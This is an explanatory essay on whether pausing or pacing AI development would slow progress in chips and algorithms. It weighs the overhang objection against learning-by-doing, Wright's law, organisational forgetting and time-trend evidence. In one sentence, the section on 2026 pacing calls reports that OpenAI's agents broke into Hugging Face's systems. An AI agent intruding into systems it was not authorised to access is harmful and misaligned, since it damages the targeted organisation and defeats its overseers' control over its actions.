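# Learning by doing and induced innovation: does restraining the use of AI also slow progress in chips and algorithms?

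## The overhang objection and the reply that inputs depend on use

In debates about AI policy, an overhang is the gap between the AI capability that available inputs would allow and what developers have built. The inputs to AI progress are chips, algorithms (the methods for training and running models), and supporting infrastructure such as software tools, data centres and trained people. A restraint is any rule or agreement that temporarily limits the training, deployment or use of AI. Critics often argue that the inputs would keep improving during a restraint, so progress would jump when it ended. Defenders answer that chips and algorithms improve largely because people use AI and pay for it, so a restraint would slow the inputs too.

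Defenders of restraint base their reply on two ideas from the economics of technology. Learning by doing is improvement that comes from the experience of making or using something. Its best-known form is Wright's law, which says that a product's cost falls as the total number of units ever made grows. Induced innovation is research whose amount or direction responds to prices and market size. The size of the overhang that a restraint would leave depends on how much these two mechanisms drive progress in chips and algorithms.

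### The objection

The argument became common in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. Later that year, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about a pause. The participants were forecasters, campaigners and writers concerned with the long-run future. They all thought AI was dangerous, but some still opposed a pause.

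They argue that a short pause would make capability arrive in one step instead of in stages. Laboratories would stop training models above a certain size, but chip makers would keep producing faster and cheaper hardware. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods, though a little more slowly without large models to test them on. When the pause ended, every company would hurry to train on the accumulated improvements, and researchers would lose the chance to find and fix faults in the simpler systems that would have come in between. Matthew Barnett, one of the participants, extended the worry to pauses with no end date, which he expected either to collapse, releasing the whole overhang, or to need ever harsher international pressure to continue.

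A later post, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, found no past cases of overhang. It illustrates the worry with a worldwide ban on capability progress that lasts five years and then ends completely. The worry is that developers could then immediately train systems with far more compute (computing power) than before, and capability would grow extremely fast, or leap, until it returned to its previous trend.

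That return to trend is an assumption, and the size of the jump depends on it. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman set out two simple models of what follows a pause. In one, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising and laboratories catch up with it as soon as they are allowed to. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate. If f(t) is the capability that developers would have reached at time t without a pause, and the pause lasts T years, then under the catch-up model capability returns to f(t) and the jump is worth T years of progress. Under the resumption model capability follows f(t − T), so there is no jump and everything arrives T years late.

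Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but says he does not know where. Suppose, for illustration, that the inputs together advance at 40 per cent of their usual speed during a five-year pause. Developers could then jump ahead by about two years' worth of progress when the pause ended, leaving three years of delay. The overhang objection is stronger the closer the true figure is to 100 per cent.

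A jump also requires the limit to end abruptly. Stein-Perlman lists several ways this might happen: a law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it for fear of a foreign rival. A ceiling that rose in steps would release the stored progress gradually, whatever had happened to the inputs in the meantime.

### The reply

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong forum post written in August 2023 and published in 2024, makes this reply. The author separates two claims that critics often conflate: that a pause does net harm because of the overhang, and that a pause helps less than people expect. Net harm is much harder to establish, since a side effect of the pause would have to outweigh the benefit of the delay. People who allege it usually believe that alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, advances mostly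 through the study of very capable models. They also believe that the rebound would be fast enough to leave researchers less time with such models than they would have had without a pause. The author disputes only the belief about the rebound.

On this account, a pause lowers demand for nearly every input at once. Companies make fewer chips and invest less in improving them and in the capacity to produce them. Laboratories spend less on research and on tools for large training runs, and fewer people enter the field. Any one of these shortfalls can hold up progress by itself. The author would find a spike after the pause much less surprising if the pause suppressed only chip production and everything else continued at full speed. Many improvements must also come one after another because each builds on the last, so large parts of a projected overhang "may take nearly as long to traverse after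 a pause" as they would have without one.

The damage that critics fear also depends on how quickly developers would use up the overhang. Suppose that without a pause, the final stretch before superintelligence would last about two years, and that alignment researchers would do their most valuable work in it. After a pause, they would have much less time for that work only if developers used up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year. The author doubts that anyone could move so fast.

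The post cites the shortage of AI chips in 2023 as evidence. Chips were still scarce in 2026. In May, Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reported that the price of renting an H100, a processor that Nvidia launched in 2022, had risen by around 30 per cent since November. But the shortage shows only that laboratories have no idle stock of chips to fall back on today. It doesn't show what chip makers would do over several years of restraint. With laboratories buying less in those years, the shortage might end, leaving plenty of chips on sale the day the limit was lifted.

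Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, arrived at a similar doubt about catching up by listing the ways in which AI progress feeds its own inputs:

- AI tools speed up research.
- AI products earn revenue, which pays for more spending, and the promise of greater capability draws in investment as well.
- A laboratory with strong models finds it easier to hire researchers and to keep them.
- Capable models generate useful data, or lead their users to generate it.
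- Impressive systems attract more people to the lines of research that produced them.

One loop works against progress, since a frightening capability could turn governments, companies or the public against further work. He judges that the loops together still help progress. Practice also matters. A team would do better on a training run of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations if it had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he does not know how much better. Each loop is plausible, but he does not estimate the size of any of them.

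### What the reply has to establish

The two sides disagree about whether progress is what economists call exogenous or endogenous. Progress in a product is exogenous if it does not depend on how much of that product anyone makes or sells, and endogenous if production, sales or expected sales of the product cause it. A neighbourhood bakery benefits from both kinds. Its ovens improve because the oven maker sells to thousands of kitchens, which is exogenous to the bakery, and its bakers get quicker because they bake every day, which is endogenous. If the town closes the bakery for two years, better ovens will be on sale when it reopens, but the bakers will be out of practice. If the bakery had been buying most of the ovens, the ovens might not have improved much either.

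For a long time AI was a small customer of a large chip industry. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers made close to 100 million graphics processors a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, mainly for video games, and AI developers could use the same kind of chip for language models. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, was describing that situation when he warned of overhangs building up during lulls in AI. In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024), he wrote that trends such as cheaper computing "span across many industries" and might continue regardless of AI's own cycles.

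According to Second Thoughts, the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 1,000 since the start of 2022, which demand from gamers cannot explain. By 2026 Leicht himself expected a pause to weaken the market that drives data centre construction, as he wrote in a comment under *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply to one of his essays. This did not reassure him, because he thought developers would still know that advanced AI was feasible and would look for other routes to it, perhaps ones that the people designing a pause had not anticipated.

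The reply works only if use causes a large part of the growth in AI's inputs, the restraint actually reduces that use, and the inputs do not quickly make up the lost growth after the restraint ends. If any of these conditions fails, much of the overhang remains.

Restricting use could increase some inputs to progress as well as reduce others, because scarcity can also stimulate research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Cruxes for overhang* suggested that laboratories put little effort into the harder efficiency gains while their compute keeps growing. On this view, a limit on compute would push them to pursue those gains, and some of the resulting techniques might still work at larger scale when compute became plentiful again. Stein-Perlman doubts that laboratories make such a trade. He has a vague sense that research staff do not switch so easily from scaling up to inventing algorithms,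 and he does not think lack of money limits algorithmic work. He also asks why a laboratory would have left easy algorithmic progress undone.

Whether a restraint reduces use depends on what it forbids. A rule against new training runs can leave every existing product on sale. A rule against deployment cuts revenue but, as Stein-Perlman points out, lets laboratories keep learning from the models they train privately. Critics and defenders of "a pause" have often had different rules in mind.

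The reply offers the least evidence on how fast lost growth returns. It is reasonable to judge that engineering improvements must follow one another in sequence, but *Against “argument from overhang risk”* does not measure how long the sequence takes, or how much faster a well-funded industry could complete it on a second attempt.

### The calls of 2026 to pace development

The question returned to politics in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that developers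 "may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower capability gains, but not a halt to training. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk. The overhang objection rests on a similar premise, that extra time is most useful when strong models are available to study.

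The overhang objection seems to have played little part in the public argument over these calls. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed the early complaints against the letter: regulatory capture (firms bending rules to their own advantage), virtue signalling, naivety about China, and the oddity of an industry asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. President Trump said that a slowdown would let China catch up, while Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. China was still being debated in December, when ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* challenged the common belief that Chinese laboratories would overtake American ones, and concluded that a slower United States could probably keep its lead.

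Leicht came closest to raising overhang. In the spring, before the letter, he had given the current lack of a compute overhang as one reason not to pause. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replied that overhang matters little compared with the acceleration that will come once AI research no longer needs humans. In November Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still called it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, but added that pacing "seems different". That month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also continued to reject a pause, but for other reasons: the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that developers can build it safely.

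One reason for the silence may be that pacing lets capability keep rising. Daniel Eth, quoted by Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to strap a rocket engine to the car. Pacing should leave a smaller overhang when it ends than a pause would, but an overhang still builds up for as long as the inputs grow faster than developers are allowed to exploit them.

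Several of the proposals would also leave the use of AI unchanged or increase it, and the reply is weaker in those cases. The simplest option from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have companies spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers. The companies would keep their revenue and their reason to buy chips. The group concedes that engineers would go on making models cheaper to run and that companies might stockpile data for later training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a company cuts research on new capabilities from 64 to 19 per cent of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

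In *Are we slowing down AI progress?*, the fund manager Invesco saw a slowdown as a threat to the growth in demand for compute that comes from improving models, but expected wider adoption to keep adding to demand. A fund manager's forecast is hardly disinterested. Under a rule like Larsen and Dean's, a company could switch chips from serving customers to training a new model within weeks of the limit ending, though it would have to turn away paying customers to do so.

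## How experience lowers cost: Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of building an aeroplane against the number already built. Each doubling of that number cut the labour per plane by about 20 per cent. In Hirschmann's (1964) example, the eighth plane took 80 per cent as much labour as the fourth, and the hundredth took 80 per cent as much as the fiftieth.

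Thompson (2012) reports in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright offered three explanations for the pattern and was careful not to call it a learning curve. When Wright wrote, military planners had already been applying the idea of learning to whole organisations for at least a decade.

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of economic growth on experience. According to the summary in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012), people learn by producing, and their experience grows with cumulative gross investment, which is everything that firms have ever spent on new plant and equipment. Most later researchers have counted units produced instead. The two measures could give different results under a restraint on AI. If a rule stopped companies from building data centres but let them run existing ones at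 full load, experience would stop growing on Arrow's measure but keep growing on a count of the work those centres do.

### The formula and the learning rate

Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, a study of how to divide investment among competing technologies, give the standard form of Wright's law. With the starting cost written out, it is:

c = c₁ × Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of a unit, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and Z is cumulative production, the number of units ever made. The exponent b sets how steeply cost falls as Z grows. Doubling Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

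A learning rate of 20 per cent means 2^(−b) = 0.8, which gives b ≈ 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. Cost halves after about 3.1 doublings, when the factory's cumulative output is between eight and nine times its starting level.

Wright's hypothesis was about the average labour cost of all the planes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, but many later writers apply the formula to the cost of the latest unit. The difference matters little after the first few units, because if the average cost follows the formula, the latest unit costs about (1 − b) times the average, and both fall by the same percentage each time the total number built doubles.

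Way and colleagues cite a survey by Dutton and Thomas in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5 and 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, cost halves before cumulative production has tripled, while at 5 per cent production must grow nearly 12,000-fold. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have long-run learning rates near zero.

The formula describes how cost falls as cumulative production grows, but it cannot by itself establish that production causes the fall. Governments have often assumed that it does, as Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out, and have supported young industries so that more production would lower their costs.

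### When output stops growing

Cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, so it falls more and more slowly if yearly output stays constant. A factory that makes 100 machines every year has made 100 after one year, 200 after two, 400 after four and 800 after eight. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, its cost per machine falls by a fifth in the second year, but the next fall of a fifth takes two years and the one after that takes four.

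A growing industry avoids this slowdown because its latest year's output is large compared with everything it made before. If output doubles every year, cumulative production does too, and cost falls by 20 per cent a year. Suppose such an industry has made 200 units, 100 of them in the past year, and a restraint then freezes output at 100 units a year for five years. Cumulative production rises to 700 units, about 1.8 doublings, and cost falls by a third. Without the freeze, cumulative production would have reached 6,400 units, or five doublings, and cost would have fallen by two thirds.

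Under Wright's law, a restraint can slow the fall in an input's cost without reducing anyone's use of it. In this example, the industry moves down its curve at a little over a third of its usual pace only because sales stop growing. More than half of the progress during the freeze comes in the first two years, so a longer freeze would lower the average pace further. If production stopped altogether, learning by doing would stop too.

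Way and colleagues note that the effect of experience on cost is far less evident in mature technologies, since their makers already have so much experience. An industry that would have needed 20 years to double its cumulative production loses little from a two-year pause.

### What lies behind the curve

*The Experience Curve*, a 1973 review by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group, called the effect "beyond question" but conceded that nobody had adequately explained how it works. Several things tend to happen as a factory's total output grows, and a halt would not affect them all the same way.

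Workers get better with practice. Levitt and colleagues cite the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by about 2 per cent a year for 15 years with no new investment. This growth fits poorly with Arrow's choice of investment as the measure of experience.

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, distinguishes two ways that experience improves production. In labour-intensive industries such as aircraft and shipbuilding, workers become more efficient mainly by repeating their tasks. In capital-intensive ones such as chemicals and semiconductors, engineers and managers study what the plant produces and keep making small changes to the process.

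Levitt and colleagues studied learning at a car assembly plant that had just redesigned both its car and its production line. They had records of several hundred operations on each of nearly 200,000 cars built over a year. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks, then fell more slowly to around 10. Each doubling of cumulative production cut defects by about 19 per cent. The plant's equipment hardly changed during the year, so new machinery cannot explain the improvement. When the researchers added a time trend to their calculation, defects still fell with production, not with time.

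Managers appear to have directed much of this improvement. Inspectors who examined a sample of finished cars found that the most serious faults declined fastest. Levitt and colleagues conclude that experience gives managers an opportunity to raise efficiency but does not raise it by itself. They also describe a model in which a firm divides its time between producing and learning, and does most of its learning at the start. In that model, output and quality would rise together even if nobody learned from production itself.

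That possibility weakens the reply to the overhang objection. A company with nothing to sell could still pay its engineers to experiment, but they would have fewer faults to find if it were not building cars.

Companies also buy better tools as they grow. BCG observed that firms moving down the experience curve typically replace labour with capital, and that costs do not fall as expected when a firm limits investment by insisting on high returns. A firm may learn from experience which machine it needs, but it still has to pay for the machine, and a restraint that cuts revenue makes that harder.

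Larger plants also lower costs. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, cite a finding by Bela Gold that doubling the size of a blast furnace cuts its cost by about 40 per cent. Economies of scale depend on a firm's current output, as Way and colleagues point out, whereas learning depends on its cumulative output. In a growing industry both rise together, so researchers who fit a curve to cumulative production can mistake savings from scale for savings from experience. A halt would suspend the savings from scale, but the large plants would still be there when demand returned.

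Some research pays only at high volume. An improvement that costs $10 million to develop and saves $1 a unit is worthwhile only if the firm expects to sell more than ten million units. The decision to fund it depends on expected sales, not past production. Firms could therefore stop such research as soon as a government announced a long restraint, before output had fallen, or continue it through a short one.

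Investment may also respond abruptly to demand. Way and colleagues model an investor who divides money between two technologies whose costs fall with experience. Under some conditions, the investor should put little money into the faster-learning technology if demand is below a critical level, and most of the money into it if demand is above that level. A restraint that pushed expected demand just below the critical level would therefore have a much larger effect than one that left it just above.

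Researchers can test some of these explanations by breaking a product's cost into its parts. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) refined a method that others had developed for solar panels and nuclear reactors. It split the cost of electricity from American coal plants between 1882 and 2006 into fuel, maintenance and capital, and calculated fuel and capital costs from physical quantities. For example, the fuel cost per unit of electricity is the price of a ton of coal, including transport, divided by the energy in that ton and by the plant's efficiency.

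The parts behaved quite differently:

- The efficiency of the plants rose more than tenfold over the first 80 years, from below 3 per cent, and then stayed at 32 to 34 per cent for about 50 years.
- The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off.
- The price of coal fluctuated throughout with no trend up or down.

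American utilities kept burning coal, so their cumulative output continued to grow after the two main sources of improvement had stopped producing gains. Physical limits explain some of the stall in efficiency. The steam cycles in current designs can convert at most about 46 per cent of the fuel's energy, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment reduce that by roughly a third. But European and Japanese plants continued to improve during the same decades, so physical limits were not the only obstacle in the United States.

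Coal shows why it is risky to project a learning rate far ahead, since experience may lower some parts of a cost but not others. But breaking the cost into parts does not separate the effect of learning from the effects of research or scale, because any of the three could have made boilers more efficient.

### How organisations forget

In Wright's formula, a unit made 20 years ago counts as much as one made last week. Benkard doubted that Boeing's rapid production of 747s in the early 1970s affected its later costs as much as production in the early 1990s, when few of the original workers were likely to remain.

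He tested the idea on the L-1011 TriStar, an airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. The labour needed for each plane fell along a classic learning curve until the 112th plane. That plane, built in the fifth year of production, took about one sixth as many hours as the first. Then the hours began to rise. Demand for airliners was volatile, and Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Labour per plane reached a second peak in March 1980, when output had already recovered.

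Benkard's explanation was that Lockheed had lost experience when it laid off workers and could not rehire all of them later. A union contract made the loss worse. It let senior workers claim better jobs that opened up and displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so a single opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn.

To measure the loss, Benkard replaced cumulative production with a stock of experience that fades:

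E(t) = δ × E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

E(t) is experience in month t, q is the number of planes completed in a month, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The best fit gave δ = 0.96, so 61 per cent of Lockheed's experience at the start of a year survived to the end of it. Labour per plane fell by about 36 per cent for each doubling of this surviving experience. Wright's formula, which assumes no forgetting, gave a learning rate of only 18 per cent when fitted to nearly all the planes.

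A new version of the plane, the shorter L-1011-500, explained part of the rise in hours. Only about 70 per cent of Lockheed's experience carried over to it, and the first one built needed around 25 per cent more labour than the basic model would have. Benkard also checked other explanations, including a 1977 strike and the cost of changing the rate of production, but none accounted for the rise.

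Forgetting is easy to miss when production is steady. Much of the early evidence for learning curves came from military aircraft, which manufacturers often built on smooth schedules. Benkard notes that the same military data could fit either a learning rate of 20 per cent with no forgetting or one of 25 per cent with 5 per cent forgetting. Those curves are therefore little guide to what happens when orders collapse.

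Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, had already concluded that knowledge gained through production fades quickly, and that measuring learning by cumulative output greatly overstates how long it lasts. Argote and Epple (1990) listed forgetting and staff turnover among the reasons some organisations improve remarkably with experience while others show little or no learning.

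Some of this evidence came from American shipyards in the Second World War, but Thompson (2007) went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had reported, perhaps none. The TriStar is better evidence, but it is one model of aeroplane from one company with an unusual union contract. When Benkard wrote, researchers had documented forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all rely heavily on labour and have high staff turnover.

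### People, machines and documents

How much an organisation forgets during a halt depends on where it keeps what it has learned. The car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied added a second shift seven weeks after the first. The new workers had spent only a week watching their colleagues, but their defect rate was lower than the first shift's from the outset and stayed about 5 to 10 per cent lower on average through the year. Absences also made little difference to quality. Most of what the plant had learned therefore seems to have been in its equipment and organisation, not in the skills of particular people.

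This knowledge was still specific to the product. When the plant introduced a second version of the car, that version started with many more defects than the original and took four weeks to come down to the same level. A third version still had about 16 defects per car near the end of the year, compared with 8 for the others. If engineers resumed work after a restraint by building a new generation of a product, part of their experience might no longer apply.

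Knowledge can also fade when it does not depend on particular workers. Levitt and colleagues estimated that the car plant lost 3 to 7 per cent of its experience every week. At that rate, 3 to 20 per cent would remain after 45 weeks without production. The estimate is weak because allowing for forgetting barely improved the fit of their model, and some of the apparent loss may reflect the new versions, which raised defects later in the year. Benkard's estimate of forgetting shrank when he allowed for Lockheed's new aircraft model.

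Suppose a factory like Lockheed's had long been producing at a steady rate, stopped for two years, and then resumed at the old rate. By a rough calculation from Benkard's figures, it would restart with about 38 per cent of its experience, and the first new planes would need around 85 per cent more labour than the last ones before the halt. Labour per plane would still be 36 per cent above the old level after a year of renewed production, and 18 per cent above it after two years.

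If no experience were forgotten, the same factory would resume where it had stopped, as in Stein-Perlman's resumption model. If some is forgotten, it restarts from a worse position and loses more time. In either case, learning by doing adds nothing to an overhang while production is stopped.

The calculation probably overstates the loss for industries that keep more of their knowledge in machines and written procedures. It also goes beyond the evidence, because neither Lockheed nor the car plant stopped production for two years and then restarted.

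Companies have some control over how much experience they lose. Benkard suggests that a firm might keep workers through a slump even without enough work for them, or arrange to rehire them. A company facing a six-month restraint with a fixed end date would have good reason to do this, but much less reason if the restraint had no end date. An open-ended restraint would therefore probably cause companies to lose more experience than a short one, even in its first few months.

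## The case that progress does not depend on production

An alternative to Wright's law is a time trend, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. Researchers also call this the generalised Moore's law, after the engineer Gordon Moore, who predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. If chips and algorithms improved this way, restraining AI would not slow their progress, and the overhang would be as large as critics fear.

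### Why both laws fit the same past

The formula for the time trend is:

c(t) = c₀ × e^(−mt)

Here c₀ is the cost at the start, t is the time in years, and m is the yearly rate at which cost falls. Production appears nowhere in it, yet it usually fits the same history as Wright's law. Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, explained why in 1979. Suppose that cumulative production grows at a constant yearly rate r, so that Z(t) = Z₀ × e^(rt). Putting this into Wright's formula, c = c₁ × Z^(−b), gives:

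c(t) = c₁ × Z₀^(−b) × e^(−brt)

The first two factors never change, so cost falls at the constant yearly rate b × r, exactly as it would under a time trend with m = b × r. For the industry in the earlier example, whose cumulative production doubled every year at a learning rate of 20 per cent, r is about 0.69 and b about 0.32, so b × r is about 0.22, which is the same fall of 20 per cent a year.

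The same identity holds if cost falls at rate m for reasons unrelated to production while cumulative production grows at rate r. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will still find a perfect experience curve, with b = m/r.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated these quantities for 51 products and technologies, five of which are listed below. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.446 means cost falls by 36 per cent a year.

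| Technology | Growth of cumulative production (r) | Wright's exponent (b) | b × r | Measured rate of cost decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM memory chips | 0.634 | 0.680 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Transistors | 0.582 | 0.849 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Solar panels | 0.318 | 0.380 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Beer | 0.146 | 0.235 | 0.034 | 0.036 |
| Wind turbines | 0.357 | 0.071 | 0.025 | 0.038 |

The product b × r is close to the measured rate for everything except wind turbines, whose cumulative production grew much less steadily. The researchers calculated b from the same records as the other figures, so a close match is almost automatic wherever cumulative production grew steadily, and it does not show that production lowered costs.

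Growth in cumulative production is steady because one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. A formula derived by Lafond and colleagues shows that if an industry's output grows by about 10 per cent a year on average, growth in its cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as growth in its output. An ordinary recession therefore does little to help researchers tell the two laws apart.

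A long restraint would make the two laws' predictions diverge, because it would push production off its trend. Suppose memory chips were still improving at the rates in the table. Over five years of normal growth, both laws would predict a fall in cost to about a ninth of its starting level. If a restraint froze yearly output for those five years, the time trend would still predict a ninth, but Wright's law would predict 38 per cent. If production stopped, Wright's law would predict no fall in cost.

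The two laws would be much harder to tell apart after a freeze of only one year. Cost would fall by 28 per cent under Wright's law and 36 per cent under the time trend, and the yearly change in memory prices has often differed from its average by more than that gap. A short restraint would probably end before anyone could tell from prices which law was right.

### Forecasting tests

If both laws fit the past, one might still forecast better. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested this by hindcasting. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, then compared its predictions with what happened afterwards. They used cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, with 10 to 39 years of data for each, and obtained 37,745 forecast errors.

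Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but the time trend was almost as accurate. Errors grew at nearly the same rate under every law as forecasts reached further ahead, and the evidence that the time trend did worse at long range was of borderline statistical significance. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that predicts cost from the current year's output alone, as economies of scale would suggest. It did worse than the others at short range, so cumulative production seems to contain some information that yearly output lacks. But the gap was small, and the researchers conclude that scale matters too. Another formula, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, combined cumulative production with a time trend. It fitted past data well but made large and inconsistent errors when predicting new data,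 and they removed it from the comparison. When two possible causes have always grown together, past data contain too little information to separate their effects.

Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different statistical method on 51 technologies, mostly from the same database. They estimated each law from only five yearly changes at a time, then forecast the years that followed. Wright's law again did only slightly better. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, as one would expect from Sahal's identity.

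The Wright's law forecasts had an advantage in this test because they used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The figures helped little, and Lafond and colleagues show that they could not have helped much even if Wright's law is true, because the two methods have the same expected errors when cumulative production grows steadily.

According to Lafond and colleagues, however, a 2008 study by Alberth found experience curves vastly superior to a time trend. Alberth measured how far ahead he was forecasting in doublings of production instead of years, and used fewer forecasts. The larger and more systematic tests deserve more weight, but none of them settles what would happen if production stopped growing.

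Whether progress depends on production matters little for forecasting as long as industries keep growing as usual. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) modelled cost as a random walk with drift, in which cost falls by a typical percentage each year, plus or minus a chance disturbance. They tested the model on 53 technologies and could calculate in advance how large the forecast errors were likely to be, without using production figures. The dependence on production does matter for designing a restraint, because a restraint could change how production grows.

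Nagy and colleagues write that telling the laws apart would require enough examples in which production does not grow exponentially, and that their database does not contain them. Lafond's group had to leave out one such example, the electric cooking range. It had improved significantly with no growth in yearly production, but their method for estimating output before the records began works only for a growing industry. They also took most of their data from published experience curves, so products that fit Wright's law badly may be missing.

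Information technology provides weak evidence that progress does depend on production. Nagy and colleagues cite earlier work finding that it improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Wright's law can reproduce that acceleration if production also speeds up, whereas a time trend with a fixed rate cannot, and they suggest that Wright's law may prove clearly better over longer horizons. But growing research budgets could produce the same acceleration, so this does not establish that production was responsible.

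### How other progress can look like learning

Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that the usual way of measuring learning rates makes them too high, which is a problem beyond the two laws fitting equally well. In the 2000s, economists were building experience curves into models of energy and climate policy, so the models' recommendations depended partly on each technology's learning rate.

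His model has two equations. Costs fall partly through experience and partly for other reasons:

p = h + b × g

Here p is the yearly rate at which cost falls, g is the growth rate of output, b is the true learning exponent, and h is the rate at which cost would fall without any learning. Nordhaus assumes that prices fall in step with costs, and that lower prices raise sales:

g = ε × p + z

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. The last term, z, is the growth in sales that would happen at constant prices, because of rising population and incomes. A researcher who fits an ordinary experience curve divides the fall in cost by the growth in output. Solving the two equations shows what exponent that researcher will find:

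β = p/g = (h + b × z)/(ε × h + z)

This equals the true exponent b only in special cases, above all when h is zero.

Nordhaus works through an industry in which h is 1 per cent a year, z is 4 per cent and ε is 1. Suppose that nobody learns from production, so the true b is zero. Cost falls by 1 per cent a year, and the lower price adds 1 percentage point to the 4 per cent growth in sales. A researcher who compares the 1 per cent fall in cost with the 5 per cent growth in output would estimate an exponent of 0.2 instead of the true value of zero. That corresponds to a learning rate of 13 per cent, which is well within the usual range.

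If the true b is 0.25, the same formula gives 0.4. The researcher would report a learning rate of 24 per cent when the true rate is 16 per cent.

The size of the error is:

β − b = h × (1 − ε × b)/(ε × h + z)

Measured learning is therefore too high when ε × b is less than 1. The working paper prints the condition as greater than 1, but its formula and examples require less than 1. The model also makes little sense when ε × b is greater than 1, because each fall in cost would raise sales enough to cause an even larger fall, and growth would never settle at a steady rate.

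Falling prices make the true exponent hard to recover, because cost affects output as well as output affecting cost. But the estimate would be biased even if buyers ignored price. The industry with no learning would then show an exponent of 0.25, even higher than before. The bias arises because costs are falling for other reasons while output grows, and an ordinary experience curve credits the whole fall to production. At the opposite extreme, where sales grow only because prices fall, the measured exponent is 1/ε whatever the true one is, so the researcher would be measuring how buyers respond to price.

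In the industry with no learning, cost would keep falling at its full rate during a halt in production, although the experience curve predicts that progress would stop. In the industry whose true exponent is 0.25, cost normally falls by about 2.7 per cent a year. During a halt it would still fall by 1 per cent a year, or 37.5 per cent of the usual pace. A five-year halt there would create an overhang of a little under two years of progress, where the fitted curve predicts none.

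Nordhaus also tested how stable such estimates are in real data. For the US nonfarm business sector from 1948 to 2007, an experience curve alone gave a plausible exponent of 0.28. When he added a time trend, the exponent rose to 2.15, which would mean that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 77 per cent.

He then estimated the exponent for 34 American industries, from farms and textile mills to computers and trucking, using records that began in 1947 or somewhat later and ran to 2007. He considered an exponent between 0 and 0.5 plausible, but without a time trend only 4 of the 34 estimates fell in that range. The median was 1.16, the mean was 2.10, and one industry reached 10.1. When he added a time trend, the new exponents had a correlation of only 0.009 with the old ones, so an industry that seemed to learn quickly without the trend was no more likely than any other to do so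 with it.

Some exponents in Lafond and colleagues' data look suspicious in the same way. The cost of neoprene rubber fell by about 2 per cent a year while its cumulative production grew by only 1.5 per cent, so under Wright's law the learning rate would have to be 63 per cent. A third of their 51 technologies have learning rates above 40 per cent, the top of the usual range in Dutton and Thomas's survey. Part of the excess arises because the estimate of production before the records began is very large for slow-growing products. But exponents would also be this large if costs were falling for other reasons while production barely grew.

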